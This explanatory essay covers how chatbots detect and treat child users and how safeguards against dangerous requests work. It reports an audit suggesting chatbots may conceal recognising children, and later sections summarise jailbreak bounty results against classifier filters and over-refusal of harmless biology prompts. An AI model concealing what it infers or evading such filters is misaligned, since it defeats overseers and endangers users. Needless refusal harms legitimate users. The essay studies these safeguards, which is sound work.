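In *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Irvine, ran 1,050 scripted chats with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity in December 2025 and January 2026. Their program typed into each chatbot's website as a person would, opening a private browser window for every chat and never logging in.

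In 720 of the chats, the supposed user was a child aged 5, 7, 9 or 11. In the rest, it was a teenager or an adult. Explicit cues gave the child's age, birthday or school grade. Implicit cues were things a child of that age might type, which the researchers based on American school standards and the age ratings of games and television programmes. For instance, the five-year-old asked what 10 − 3 is, and the eleven-year-old wanted a fact about single-celled organisms for a science project. Younger children's messages also had worse spelling.

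In most chats, the researchers gave a single cue, asked the chatbot to guess the user's age, and then asked for a short poem about dogs to see whether it would still answer. In the longer child chats, they sent six implicit cues followed by five explicit ones and asked for a guess after each cue. They counted any guess under 13 as correct because all five services bar children under 13. Google makes an exception for children who use Gemini through an account supervised by a parent.

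| Child's supposed age | Correct after one implicit cue | Correct after six implicit cues | Correct after one explicit cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 7 | 16% | 47% | 92% |
| 9 | 6% | 47% | 95% |
| 11 | 3% | 7% | 96% |
| All four ages | 19% | 42% | 93% |

In the longer chats, accuracy reached 99% once the explicit cues began. The 42% figure is less impressive than it looks because it depends heavily on the youngest children. After six implicit cues, the chatbots recognised 10 of 15 five-year-olds but only 1 of 15 eleven-year-olds. Spelling probably accounts for much of the difference. A user who spells well and asks about cells could easily be 13, so failing to identify an eleven-year-old from those cues is hardly a mistake.

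### Did the chatbots hide what they had guessed?

Some of the wrong answers were refusals to guess. When only implicit cues pointed to a child, the chatbots willingly estimated the user's age about half the time (46–52%), compared with 61–73% when the cues pointed to a teenager or an adult. Figueira and colleagues suspect "willful ignorance", meaning that the chatbots can tell a user is a child but avoid admitting it, perhaps because of how the companies designed them. Their best example is Meta AI. It used childish language, such as slang and emojis, from early in its chats with children, but its average guess for the five-year-old stayed above 20 until she stated her age.

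These results have more innocent explanations. A chatbot can copy a user's style without working out her age. The adult cues were also easier to interpret, since few children ask for help negotiating a salary, whereas a parent might well ask how to play a Princess Peach game. In one chat, ChatGPT learned that the user was born in July 2020, correctly worked out that she was 5, then said it was kidding and that she was 16. This looks more like confusion than concealment. The audit is therefore good evidence that the chatbots were reluctant to call a user a child, but weak evidence about why.

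In either case, a company that tests age detection by asking the chatbot for a numerical age may underestimate how much the model could infer, because of this reluctance.

### Nobody got cut off

None of the five chatbots ended any of the 720 child chats, even when the child had just said how old she was. In two chats (0.3%), the chatbot recognised a child and suggested involving a trusted adult.

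This finding is more reliable than the accuracy figures because it doesn't depend on whether the implicit cues were realistic. A chatbot told "i am 9 years old" has all the information it needs. But because the researchers never logged in, they did not test systems that restrict an account, such as OpenAI's age prediction. They could not have run the same test with accounts, since each chat would have needed a new account to stop earlier cues from influencing later guesses. The companies' age rules still apply to logged-out visitors, and an account label can't protect someone who has no account.

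To find out whether the models were capable of acting, the researchers built their own chatbot on Google's Gemini 3. They gave it written instructions, without examples, to keep a running estimate of the user's age, avoid hasty conclusions from implicit cues, and, once confident that the user was under 13, tell her to speak to a parent and end the chat. With each reply, it also had to report its estimate, confidence and reasons to an administrator.

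The prototype ended 59 of the 60 chats in which a child gave an explicit cue. In the other, it could not rule out that a sixth-grader was 13. After a single implicit cue, it ended only 6 of 72 child chats, all with five-year-olds. In the longer chats, it cut off every child before the fourth request for a guess and before any child had stated an age. The existing chatbots' failure to act was therefore due more to instructions and product design than to ability.

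It is less clear how the prototype would treat real users. Figueira and colleagues wrote the cues themselves, because they knew of no collection of children's chats with AI and thought it would be unethical to recruit children to use services that bar them. Real children change the subject, share devices and paste in text that someone else wrote. Real adults sometimes resemble the scripted children. A teacher might want a simple fact about cells for a class project, and someone learning English might misspell short words. Adult cues about salaries and family dinners can't show how often the prototype would remove such users. Repeatedly asking the chatbots to guess the user's age may also have made them more sensitive to age cues than they normally would be.

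The researchers accept that some children would get around a gate like theirs. They see it as a minimum protection for a child who tries a chatbot innocently and wouldn't bother to evade the check.

### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI's system estimates a user's age from the account's history. Besides the stated age, times of use and general topics already mentioned, it considers how long the account has existed and patterns in its use. The topics provide the kind of implicit cue the Irvine researchers tested, but over months of conversation instead of six messages.

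OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026) says that users are automatically given the teen version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. In this version, ChatGPT should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who have linked their accounts can get alerts in some high-risk situations, and OpenAI was adding alerts about eating disorders. A ten-year-old whom the system recognises as a minor would apparently get this version too, although OpenAI says its services are not for children under 13.

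If new activity changes the prediction from adult to under 18, OpenAI moves the account to the teen version and emails the user an invitation to verify her age. The account stays open, so a misclassified adult loses much less than she would under the prototype's response. She can appeal at any time through Persona, the outside company that checks ages. OpenAI doesn't offer verification on every account, so other users have to check whether it is available to them.

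At the August launch, OpenAI was still choosing the safer version when unsure about a user's age, according to Le360's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens*. How much this policy protects depends on how sure OpenAI must be before it treats someone as an adult, and its published explanations don't give a threshold. A new account has almost no history, so applying the policy strictly would start nearly everyone in the teen version.

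The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to The Decoder and Keegan in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. This is the only known error rate. About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version. These errors would matter more if OpenAI launched its planned "adult mode", which would allow erotic conversations. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and the company postponed it indefinitely.

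The system also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who ended up with teen restrictions and resented having to give up more privacy to remove them. These complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Without the error rate for adults, the 12% is a poor measure of how good the system is, because OpenAI could reduce it to zero by treating everybody as a minor. As the earlier arithmetic showed, even a small error rate among adults can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

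In August OpenAI began publishing tests of how its models handle sensitive requests from under-18s. These measure what a teenager gets in the teen version. OpenAI could usefully also publish the share of minors who never reach that version and the share of adults who end up in it by mistake.

In October 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced a harsher restriction, which would end open-ended chat for under-18s the following month. This removes the risk of a harmful conversation for teenagers whom the company identifies, but does nothing for those it mistakes for adults. It also gives teenagers a stronger reason to pass as adults than a milder version of the product would. Figueira and colleagues note that Character.AI and OpenAI have both said they estimate ages internally but have disclosed little about how. A drop in the number of accounts marked as belonging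 to minors would therefore be hard to interpret. Teenagers could have stopped using companion chatbots, moved to a competitor, or stayed on with accounts classed as adult.

### Why Ofcom doubts age inference

Social media companies have used age inference for longer, and Ofcom isn't impressed with the results. Four of the services it examined ask new users for their age, then use their own models to revise it based on behaviour and account data. If a model's estimate is uncertain, or a user tries to open restricted content or change their age settings, the service may ask for stronger proof, such as a face scan or a credit card.

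Ofcom's main evidence is the comparison described earlier, in which some services applied child protections to fewer users than the number of children Ofcom thought they had. The services' figures mostly left out logged-out visitors, but two of the four said they keep sensitive content from such visitors, so some of the children missing from the figures may have been protected anyway.

The comparison could also make age inference look better than it is, because Ofcom counted the users who received child protections, and some may have been adults. A service with 1,000 child users that correctly identified 600 of them and mistook 300 adults for children would report 900, close to the true total, despite missing 400 children. Matching totals would therefore not have proved that inference worked, but a consistent shortfall suggests that it missed children.

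Surveys don't show a large improvement either. In spring 2025, before the new child-safety duties, 70% of British 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content online in the previous four weeks, compared with 73% late that year. These figures cover all kinds of services, and Ofcom warns that poor moderation or recommendation systems could be responsible instead.

Ofcom wants services to replace age inference or add a stronger method to it, unless they have reliable evidence that their version is highly effective. Age inference is not among the four methods that Ofcom identified in October for checking whether someone is 16. In its *Annex* on profiling for age assurance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, writes that inference has a place but cannot replace a robust gate on services that bar under-13s. According to Ofcom's report, the ICO accepts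 inference as a way to find under-13s who have got past such a gate, if the service can show that the method works and is proportionate.

None of this evidence covers chatbots, which may be better at recognizing children. A child who asks for help with fractions every evening reveals more than one who silently watches videos. But the doubts about age detection on social media come from companies with years of data on their users, so a chatbot developer should have to show that its system works before anyone relies on it.

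### When does a company "know" that a user is a child?

American law gives companies a reason to avoid learning that a user is a child. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires some online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It covers services aimed at these children and other services that have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's information. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can therefore avoid COPPA's requirements as long as it doesn't know that a particular user is a child.

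Figueira and colleagues argue that a chat can give a company actual knowledge that a user is a child, both when the child states her age and when it can be inferred from what she writes. The first half of the argument is stronger. Under guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, a company may, as they describe it, have actual knowledge in certain circumstances when a child announces her age, for example in a post that gives her age or school grade. Typing "I am in the 4th grade" to a chatbot is similar, although the message goes to software instead of a public page. A guess based on cartoons and spelling is much further from what the guidance describes, particularly when such guesses are so often wrong. The researchers ask regulators to clarify what "actual knowledge" means.

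If every inference that a user is a child counted as knowledge, a company could reduce its legal duties by not trying to infer users' ages. Some state laws try to prevent this by treating a company that "willfully disregards" a user's age as if it knew the age. The FTC accused YouTube in 2019, and TikTok in 2019 and 2024, of failing to remove users they knew were children. In 2025 it asked seven chatbot providers, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, about their practices with children.

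Looking for minors also affects adults' privacy, however, because OpenAI has to analyse their habits and the topics they discuss, potentially for as long as they keep their accounts. People who avoid this by verifying their age have to trust Persona instead, which deletes the selfie or identity document within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Users can also write to OpenAI to object.

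Social media companies told Ofcom that inferring age is less intrusive than demanding documents, which they would have to collect from huge numbers of young people. Inference does require less new data, but it uses existing data in a new way that the user may never notice. Chat histories are especially sensitive, since people tell chatbots things they would not post.

The privacy risk of inferring a user's age depends partly on what the company keeps. The Irvine prototype sent an administrator its reasons for every estimate, which would help with appeals and audits but would also build up a file on each child. A chatbot could instead use an estimate only within the current conversation and then discard it, leaving no permanent label on the child's account. It would have to start again in the next chat, and would probably fail each time to recognise an eleven-year-old who never mentioned her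 age. One who said she was eleven could still get a suitable answer straight away.

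## How should a model treat people whose age it does not know?

A chatbot can often give a suitable answer without knowing the user's age. Someone who writes that she wants to die needs much the same first reply at 15 as at 45. Sexual role-play is different, because an adult may reasonably want it but a 15-year-old should not get it. How a model should treat a user of unknown age therefore depends on the subject and on how much adults would lose if everyone had the same protection.

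The division in this table draws on OpenAI's rules for teenagers and on *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology.

| Situation | Unconditional | Signal-triggered | Account-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | No methods or plans; a crisis line and a person to contact | Emergency services if the danger is immediate | An alert to a linked parent |
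| Sexual role-play | Nothing sexual about minors; off until an adult turns it on | Stop for good if the user mentions being under 18 | No first-person sexual role-play, however mild |
| Emotional dependence | No claim to have feelings, no pressure to stay | Encouragement to see other people if the user seems to have nobody else | No romantic language; controls for parents |
| Drugs or extreme dieting | Warnings, and when to get medical help | No diet targets if the user mentions symptoms or a past eating disorder | Stricter filtering of both subjects |

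### What a good answer contains

Suppose an unidentified user writes that she wants to end her life and asks for a plan. The model should believe her, ask whether she is in immediate danger, give her a crisis line that works where she lives, and suggest that she find someone to stay with her. It should leave out anything that would help her carry out a plan.

When a user needs help, their age matters mainly for deciding whom they should turn to. Telling a teenager to talk to her parents is usually good advice, but one fictional teenager in a test of ChatGPT lived with an abusive father and said that contacting him would put her life at risk. Asking "Who do you feel safe with?" works for her and for a 50-year-old man whose parents are dead.

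When a user of unknown age asks for sexual role-play, the model should decline plainly and offer something else, such as a story without sex. It shouldn't accuse the user of being a child, since they may be 40. It should answer factual questions about contraception or consent normally, because a fifteen-year-old needs that information at least as much as an adult does.

JCOTS suggests that chatbots should be incapable of sexual or romantic conversation by default, and that users should have to create an account to unlock it. Adults could then get access with one extra step. A child might also get access by giving a false birth date, so the model should also stop the sexual or romantic conversation if she mentions her ninth-grade teacher, and should not resume just because she then claims to be 25.

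Timing matters more with emotional dependence. A user might tell a chatbot that nobody else understands her and ask whether it loves her. A good answer is kind, makes clear that she is talking to software, and asks about the people in her life. A transcript on the blog of JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, shows what can happen when such an answer comes too late. The chatbot, which had called the user its girlfriend, no longer remembers her and suggests that she see a mental health professional. She says it is frightening her and begs it to be itself again.

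Each of the chatbot's replies in that transcript would look responsible on its own. The harm comes from the sudden change, and an age-prediction system could cause the same change by moving an account to a teen version after months of affectionate chat. This is a good reason to apply the rule against claiming to love users to everyone from the first message, since the chatbot would then have no such claim to withdraw.

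Another invented teenager in the ChatGPT test, 17-year-old Vivian, asked for support with a strict diet before a competition. Her proposed calorie limit might be unremarkable for a small adult trying to lose weight, but Vivian had been in residential treatment for an eating disorder and mentioned fainting and palpitations after practice. The model should give her no calorie target, explain that her symptoms need prompt medical attention, and tell her where to find help with eating disorders. It should give the same answer to an adult with the same history, but it can give a healthy adult ordinary weight-loss advice.

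The same approach works for many questions about drugs. Someone who asks about mixing a sedative with alcohol should learn that the combination can stop a person's breathing, and which signs mean they should call an ambulance. A teenager at a party and an adult with a new prescription both need to know this. The model can leave out advice on how much to take to get high, whoever is asking.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

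In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour. According to *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the model should put a teenager's safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, and should encourage offline relationships. It should take extra care with subjects including self-harm, romantic role-play, drugs, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The rest of the Spec applies to both teenagers and adults.

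In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its rules on how a model relates to teenagers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe the change as added clarity. Besides the limits on romantic language and claims of feelings mentioned earlier, the model must not claim to be conscious. It must also refuse first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it isn't explicit.

A larger revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document reorganised around five values, including harm minimisation and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them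 similar in philosophy and practice.

A day later, OpenAI announced protections against violence for all users alongside its weapons rule for teenagers, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reports.

The rules for teenagers apply based on how an account is labelled, so they may not cover a user who tells the model she is 13 if her account is labelled as an adult's.

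Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In its constitution for Claude, it generally prefers good values to fixed rules, and keeps firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would be severe or people would otherwise have a reason to manipulate the model. It wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and warns that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe.

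Anthropic worries that training Claude to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might teach it to care more about covering itself than about the person. A model that responds to a crisis only by giving a hotline number would have the same fault.

Under Anthropic's approach, Claude would weigh signs in the conversation that a user may be a child, rather than wait for a label identifying them as one. This could work even after an access gate had failed. But Anthropic accepts that judgement is less predictable than a rule and harder to evaluate. Outside testers can easily check whether a chatbot used romantic language with a teenager, but they may reasonably disagree about whether it gave enough weight to a mention of homework.

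### How chatbots treat simulated teenagers

Written rules show only what the developer intends. The most detailed test of what teenagers actually get from ChatGPT is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, roughly half before OpenAI launched its teen version in August and half afterwards. Most prompts came from accounts registered to people aged 13 to 17.

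Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental-health prompts and judged that 201 called for a crisis resource. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made. It also fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of five severe harms. It refused explicit sexual role-play, but it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person, despite the August rules.

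OpenAI had already put these accounts in the teen version, so even perfect age checks would not have prevented the missed referrals. A model better at recognizing a crisis would have made those referrals, and it would have helped adults too.

The testers also tried accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and none switched to the teen version over many days, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged the claim. OpenAI's policy is to use the teen version when it is unsure of a user's age, so its system either still classified these users as adults with high confidence or gave too little weight to what they had just typed.

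The institute tested parental alerts on more than a dozen new accounts. It linked each to a parent's account and held conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent got an alert. OpenAI replied that it can send alerts only after the accounts have been linked for about three hours. That delay may explain part of the failure, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer.

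Alerts did arrive on accounts with a long history of such conversations. Before the launch, one account sent 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource. Its linked parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after. A later account sent 450 prompts and also produced two alerts, each within an hour of the testing on that subject. A parent doesn't need hundreds of emails, so the small number of alerts is not a miss rate, but a three-day delay could matter a great deal.

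This evidence comes from an advocacy organisation's own publication, not a peer-reviewed journal. The Youth AI Safety Institute did not calculate how often its scorers agreed. It also tested the two versions at different times, so a change in the underlying model could explain some of the difference between them. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute takes money from industry, including companies whose products it evaluates.

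Earlier tests suggest that protections weaken as a conversation goes on. In November 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* rated ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI an unacceptable risk for teenagers seeking such support. The organisation worked with a mental health laboratory at Stanford, and experts sent thousands of messages from teen test accounts. Common Sense Media (2025) noted that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. *Teens Are Turning to AI for Support* reports that they did worse with subtle clues, and that over several exchanges they got distracted, played down risks and often reinforced harmful beliefs.

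*Fundamentally Unsafe* (Harrison Dupré) quotes the finding that "performance degraded dramatically" in longer conversations. Common Sense Media had reached a similar view of ChatGPT in a separate assessment. Meta told Education Week (2025) that the November testing took place before it had introduced important updates for teenagers. When another campaign group found that ChatGPT had given dangerous advice to simulated teenagers, OpenAI acknowledged that some conversations start out harmless and then shift into sensitive territory (FOX 29, *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*).

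A test that sends one message at a time will therefore tend to make a chatbot look safer than it is. Parental alerts, however, seem to have worked better with a longer history, since they arrived only after weeks of distressing conversations. A teenager who mentions suicide for the first time after months of homework questions may not set off an alert. If she talks about it every night, an alert is more likely, but the chatbot's replies may be getting worse.

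### Where laws place the duty

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, whoever the user is. Its ban on sexually explicit material protects only users whom the operator knows to be minors. Operators must also tell these minors that the chatbot isn't human and remind them every three hours to take a break.

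The suicide protocol would cover a fifteen-year-old who uses her adult brother's account, but the ban on explicit material would cover her only if the operator learned her age. Like federal privacy law, this condition gives companies some reason not to find out how old their users are.

The KIDS Act, a bill in the US Congress, relies more on recognising minors. By August 2026 the House of Representatives had passed it, but it had not become law. According to JCOTS's summary, the bill would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours. A service would have to either recognise which users are minors or give everyone the same protection, which would be easier and would also help adults in a crisis.

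In 2026, Virginia's legislature sent two chatbot bills, HB 635 and SB 796, to its Joint Commission on Technology and Science for study. Both included crisis measures for users of any age. One would also have banned minors from companion chatbots that could do things like encourage self-harm or have erotic conversations. The other, which had no special provisions for minors, would have required companies to identify any user who was becoming emotionally dependent and take steps to reduce the risk.

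JCOTS recommends that any new bill start by reducing extreme harms for all users, because it found documented emotional harm among adults as well as minors. It would also require break reminders every two hours for everyone. It admits there is little evidence so far that particular design features cause these harms across the population, but thinks the known cases are severe enough to justify acting before better evidence is available.

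Many lawmakers concentrate on children instead, possibly for political reasons. A White House executive order discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors for that reason. Of the 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, most included provisions for minors.

A duty to all users still needs someone to enforce it. Many advocacy groups withdrew support for SB 243 after industry representatives secured changes, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games. JCOTS also expects state attorneys general to struggle with enforcement because they are often understaffed and busy with other consumer cases.

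Some attorneys general have sued under existing laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it used deceptive and addictive design to hook minors. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, alleges that the company promoted ChatGPT in a way that made ordinary consumers believe it had clinical expertise. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI over a chatbot that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. The Florida and Pennsylvania claims, as JCOTS describes them, concern what the companies or their chatbots told people of any age, so they should not depend on whether a company knew a user was a child.

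### What would adults lose?

The obvious objection to protecting everyone is that it treats adults like children. Adults have a right to ask about drugs, write erotic fiction and spend time with an AI girlfriend, and most of them will come to no harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists maximising helpfulness and freedom for users first among its general principles. There may also be a constitutional problem in the United States, because the First Amendment protects the right to listen as well as to speak. JCOTS thinks it is too early to know whether anyone will challenge the chatbot laws on those grounds.

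Defenders of unconditional protections reply that many of these protections inconvenience adults very little. If an adult says she wants to die, offering her a crisis line may save her life, and she loses only a few seconds if she doesn't need it. Adults also lose little when a chatbot doesn't pretend to be human or to hold a medical licence.

But "crisis support" can mean much more than a phone number. One of the Virginia bills would have required companies to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours if a user showed signs of a mental health crisis. For an adult venting after a bad day, that could mean a police officer at the door. To send help, the company would have to know who she was and where she lived. Some adults would stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew this could happen, including some who had nobody else to tell. A company can offer anyone a crisis line on slight evidence,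 but it should have much stronger evidence before it calls emergency services.

Even a hotline number becomes a burden if the model gives it too readily. A widow who wants to talk about her husband's death may feel dismissed if every reply ends with one. The model should decide whether to give the number based on what she says about her own safety, and keep talking to her afterward.

Companionship is a harder case because 14% of American adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, according to a survey that JCOTS cites, and banning affectionate language for everyone would take away something many of them value. JCOTS suggests making the ban a default that adults can change, which preserves their choice but again relies on an access gate that children can bypass. The rule against claiming to have feelings is easier to defend for all ages, because it protects adults from being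 misled and still lets the chatbot be friendly.

An adult who is going to take a drug regardless may be safer with precise information, and a refusal could send her to a worse source. In the earlier formula, the harm to people like her counts against the protection. A model can give everyone the warnings and the signs of an overdose while withholding a recreational dose, but some adults will be worse off as a result.

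## Which safeguards against dangerous requests work whoever is asking?

Someone who asks for help with a nerve agent, a virus or an attack on a hospital's computers puts other people at risk, whereas someone who asks how much of a drug to take is mostly risking their own health. When other people are at risk, the user's age hardly matters. It would help to know whether the user means harm, but access gates don't detect intent. The safeguards against biological, chemical and cyber misuse differ in what they need to work.

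| What the safeguard needs | Examples | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's identity | Vetted access for biologists or security teams | A stolen or borrowed identity |
| A history of behaviour, often across accounts | Bans; stricter refusals for suspicious users | A new account, or one that many people share |
| Control of the computer running the model | Filters on requests and answers | A copy of the model running elsewhere |
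| None of these | Trained refusals, limits on harmful detail, missing knowledge | Misleading the model, or training it further |

In September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic had to detect them first. One of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards also depends on detection, since OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A dangerous user whom OpenAI hasn't flagged gets the same answers as everyone else, so the ordinary limits have to work against that user too.

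### Refusals that depend on the wording

Developers usually use two stages of training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. They first train it on example requests paired with the answers they want. Then the model writes its own answers, and they reward it for helping with harmless requests and declining harmful ones. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the model can refuse without information about the user or help from the host.

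Some refusal training makes a model's response depend on how a request sounds. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more like a plot. This kind of training works a bit like an access gate, because it lets through anyone who seems legitimate and can turn away a fireworks technician who phrases a question badly.

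### Limiting the harmful detail instead

OpenAI introduced an alternative, safe-completion training, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It focuses on what an answer would enable, and much less on what the user seems to want. The model learns to answer harmless questions fully, to give general guidance without operational detail on restricted subjects, and to decline with a reason and some alternatives when even partial help would be unsafe.

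In the second stage of training, each answer earns a reward of:

r = h × s

Here h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. With invented scores, a complete set of bomb-making instructions might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the regulations and recommends certified equipment might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the most useful answer that leaves out the dangerous part. When GPT-5 received the neutral question about fireworks, it withheld the figures and pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data sheets.

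The model should still consider a user's intent when the user states it. If someone says they plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give anyone else.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. They graded both models' answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's traffic. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, and its safe answers were more helpful, especially on malicious prompts. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 improved on o3 by more than this, but those two models differ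 in many other ways.

On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, the matched models were equally safe, and safe completions raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts, 14.7% posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. When an unsafe answer is less detailed, someone who has bypassed an access gate learns less from it.

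OpenAI's AI graders produced most of these results, and the prompts came from normal use, so the results are weak evidence about people who work hard to mislead the model. A safe completion also limits only one answer at a time, and someone can combine harmless-looking pieces from many conversations. The main drawback is for professionals, since a licensed technician gets the same incomplete answer as a bomber. The technician can look up the numbers in a data sheet, but a virologist or a security tester may have no equivalent source.

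OpenAI has since made its models harder to mislead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model also refuses fewer harmless requests. These are the company's own tests, and 8.5% is still a high success rate for someone who can try again.

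### Filters on requests and answers

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the filters should block and allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry.

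The researchers had a model without safety training write requests and answers of both kinds. They then translated and reworded these examples, added known tricks for getting past safeguards, and mixed in harmless material to teach the filters not to block too much. One filter checks the request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off if that likelihood is too high. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

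To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of their 113 reports described a method that got all ten answers, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the early version also refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product.

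An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without filters. The 405 testers never attacked this version, however, so Anthropic had shown strong resistance to people and a tolerable cost only in separate systems.

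Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of the testers' requests. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and a model with trained refusals to about 14%, so refusals added very little protection against people who were trying hard. A filter on requests lowered the rate to 2%, and adding a filter on answers lowered it to 0.5%. These figures don't apply to blunt requests, which trained refusals handle well, because the testers had disguised theirs so thoroughly that even the unprotected model often gave little of use.

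### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's older filters checked requests and answers separately, so they could miss an exchange that was dangerous only when taken as a whole. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with a single filter that checks both together. This took 50% more compute, so they added a lighter check that covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the filter. In the final design, the lighter check is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. It adds almost no compute because the model has already done most of the computation, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic on to the filter.

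| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter reading both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then a filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A "serious weakness" was a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The final system had the lowest rate, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. But testers found only one serious weakness in it, which is too few for a firm comparison. If the final system had been no better than the oldest, they would have found three or four on average, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance.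 Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

The cost saving is much clearer. The probe also adds a different kind of evidence. Its judgements overlapped less with the filter's than two filters' judgements did with each other, so a probe and a filter are closer to independent, which makes the second layer more useful.

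The improvement in over-refusal is smaller than it may look. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025, but when they measured a system of the older design themselves, they got 0.073%. At 0.05%, the filters block one request in 2,000, and some of those blocks are presumably correct.

An average over all of Claude's traffic also hides who gets refused, because few people ask about pathogens. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, runs a test of 542 prompts written by experts. Some are about subjects that could lead to catastrophe, and others are about harmless biology, including questions close to the boundary between the two. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts in October. This rose to about 57% in early November, while most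 other models hardly changed. Most biologists' questions are further from the boundary than these, but a scientist who works close to it could find the model much less useful.

A biology filter that can't distinguish scientists from intruders will also refuse some legitimate requests, and these refusals affect a small group of people whose work may help prevent the next epidemic.

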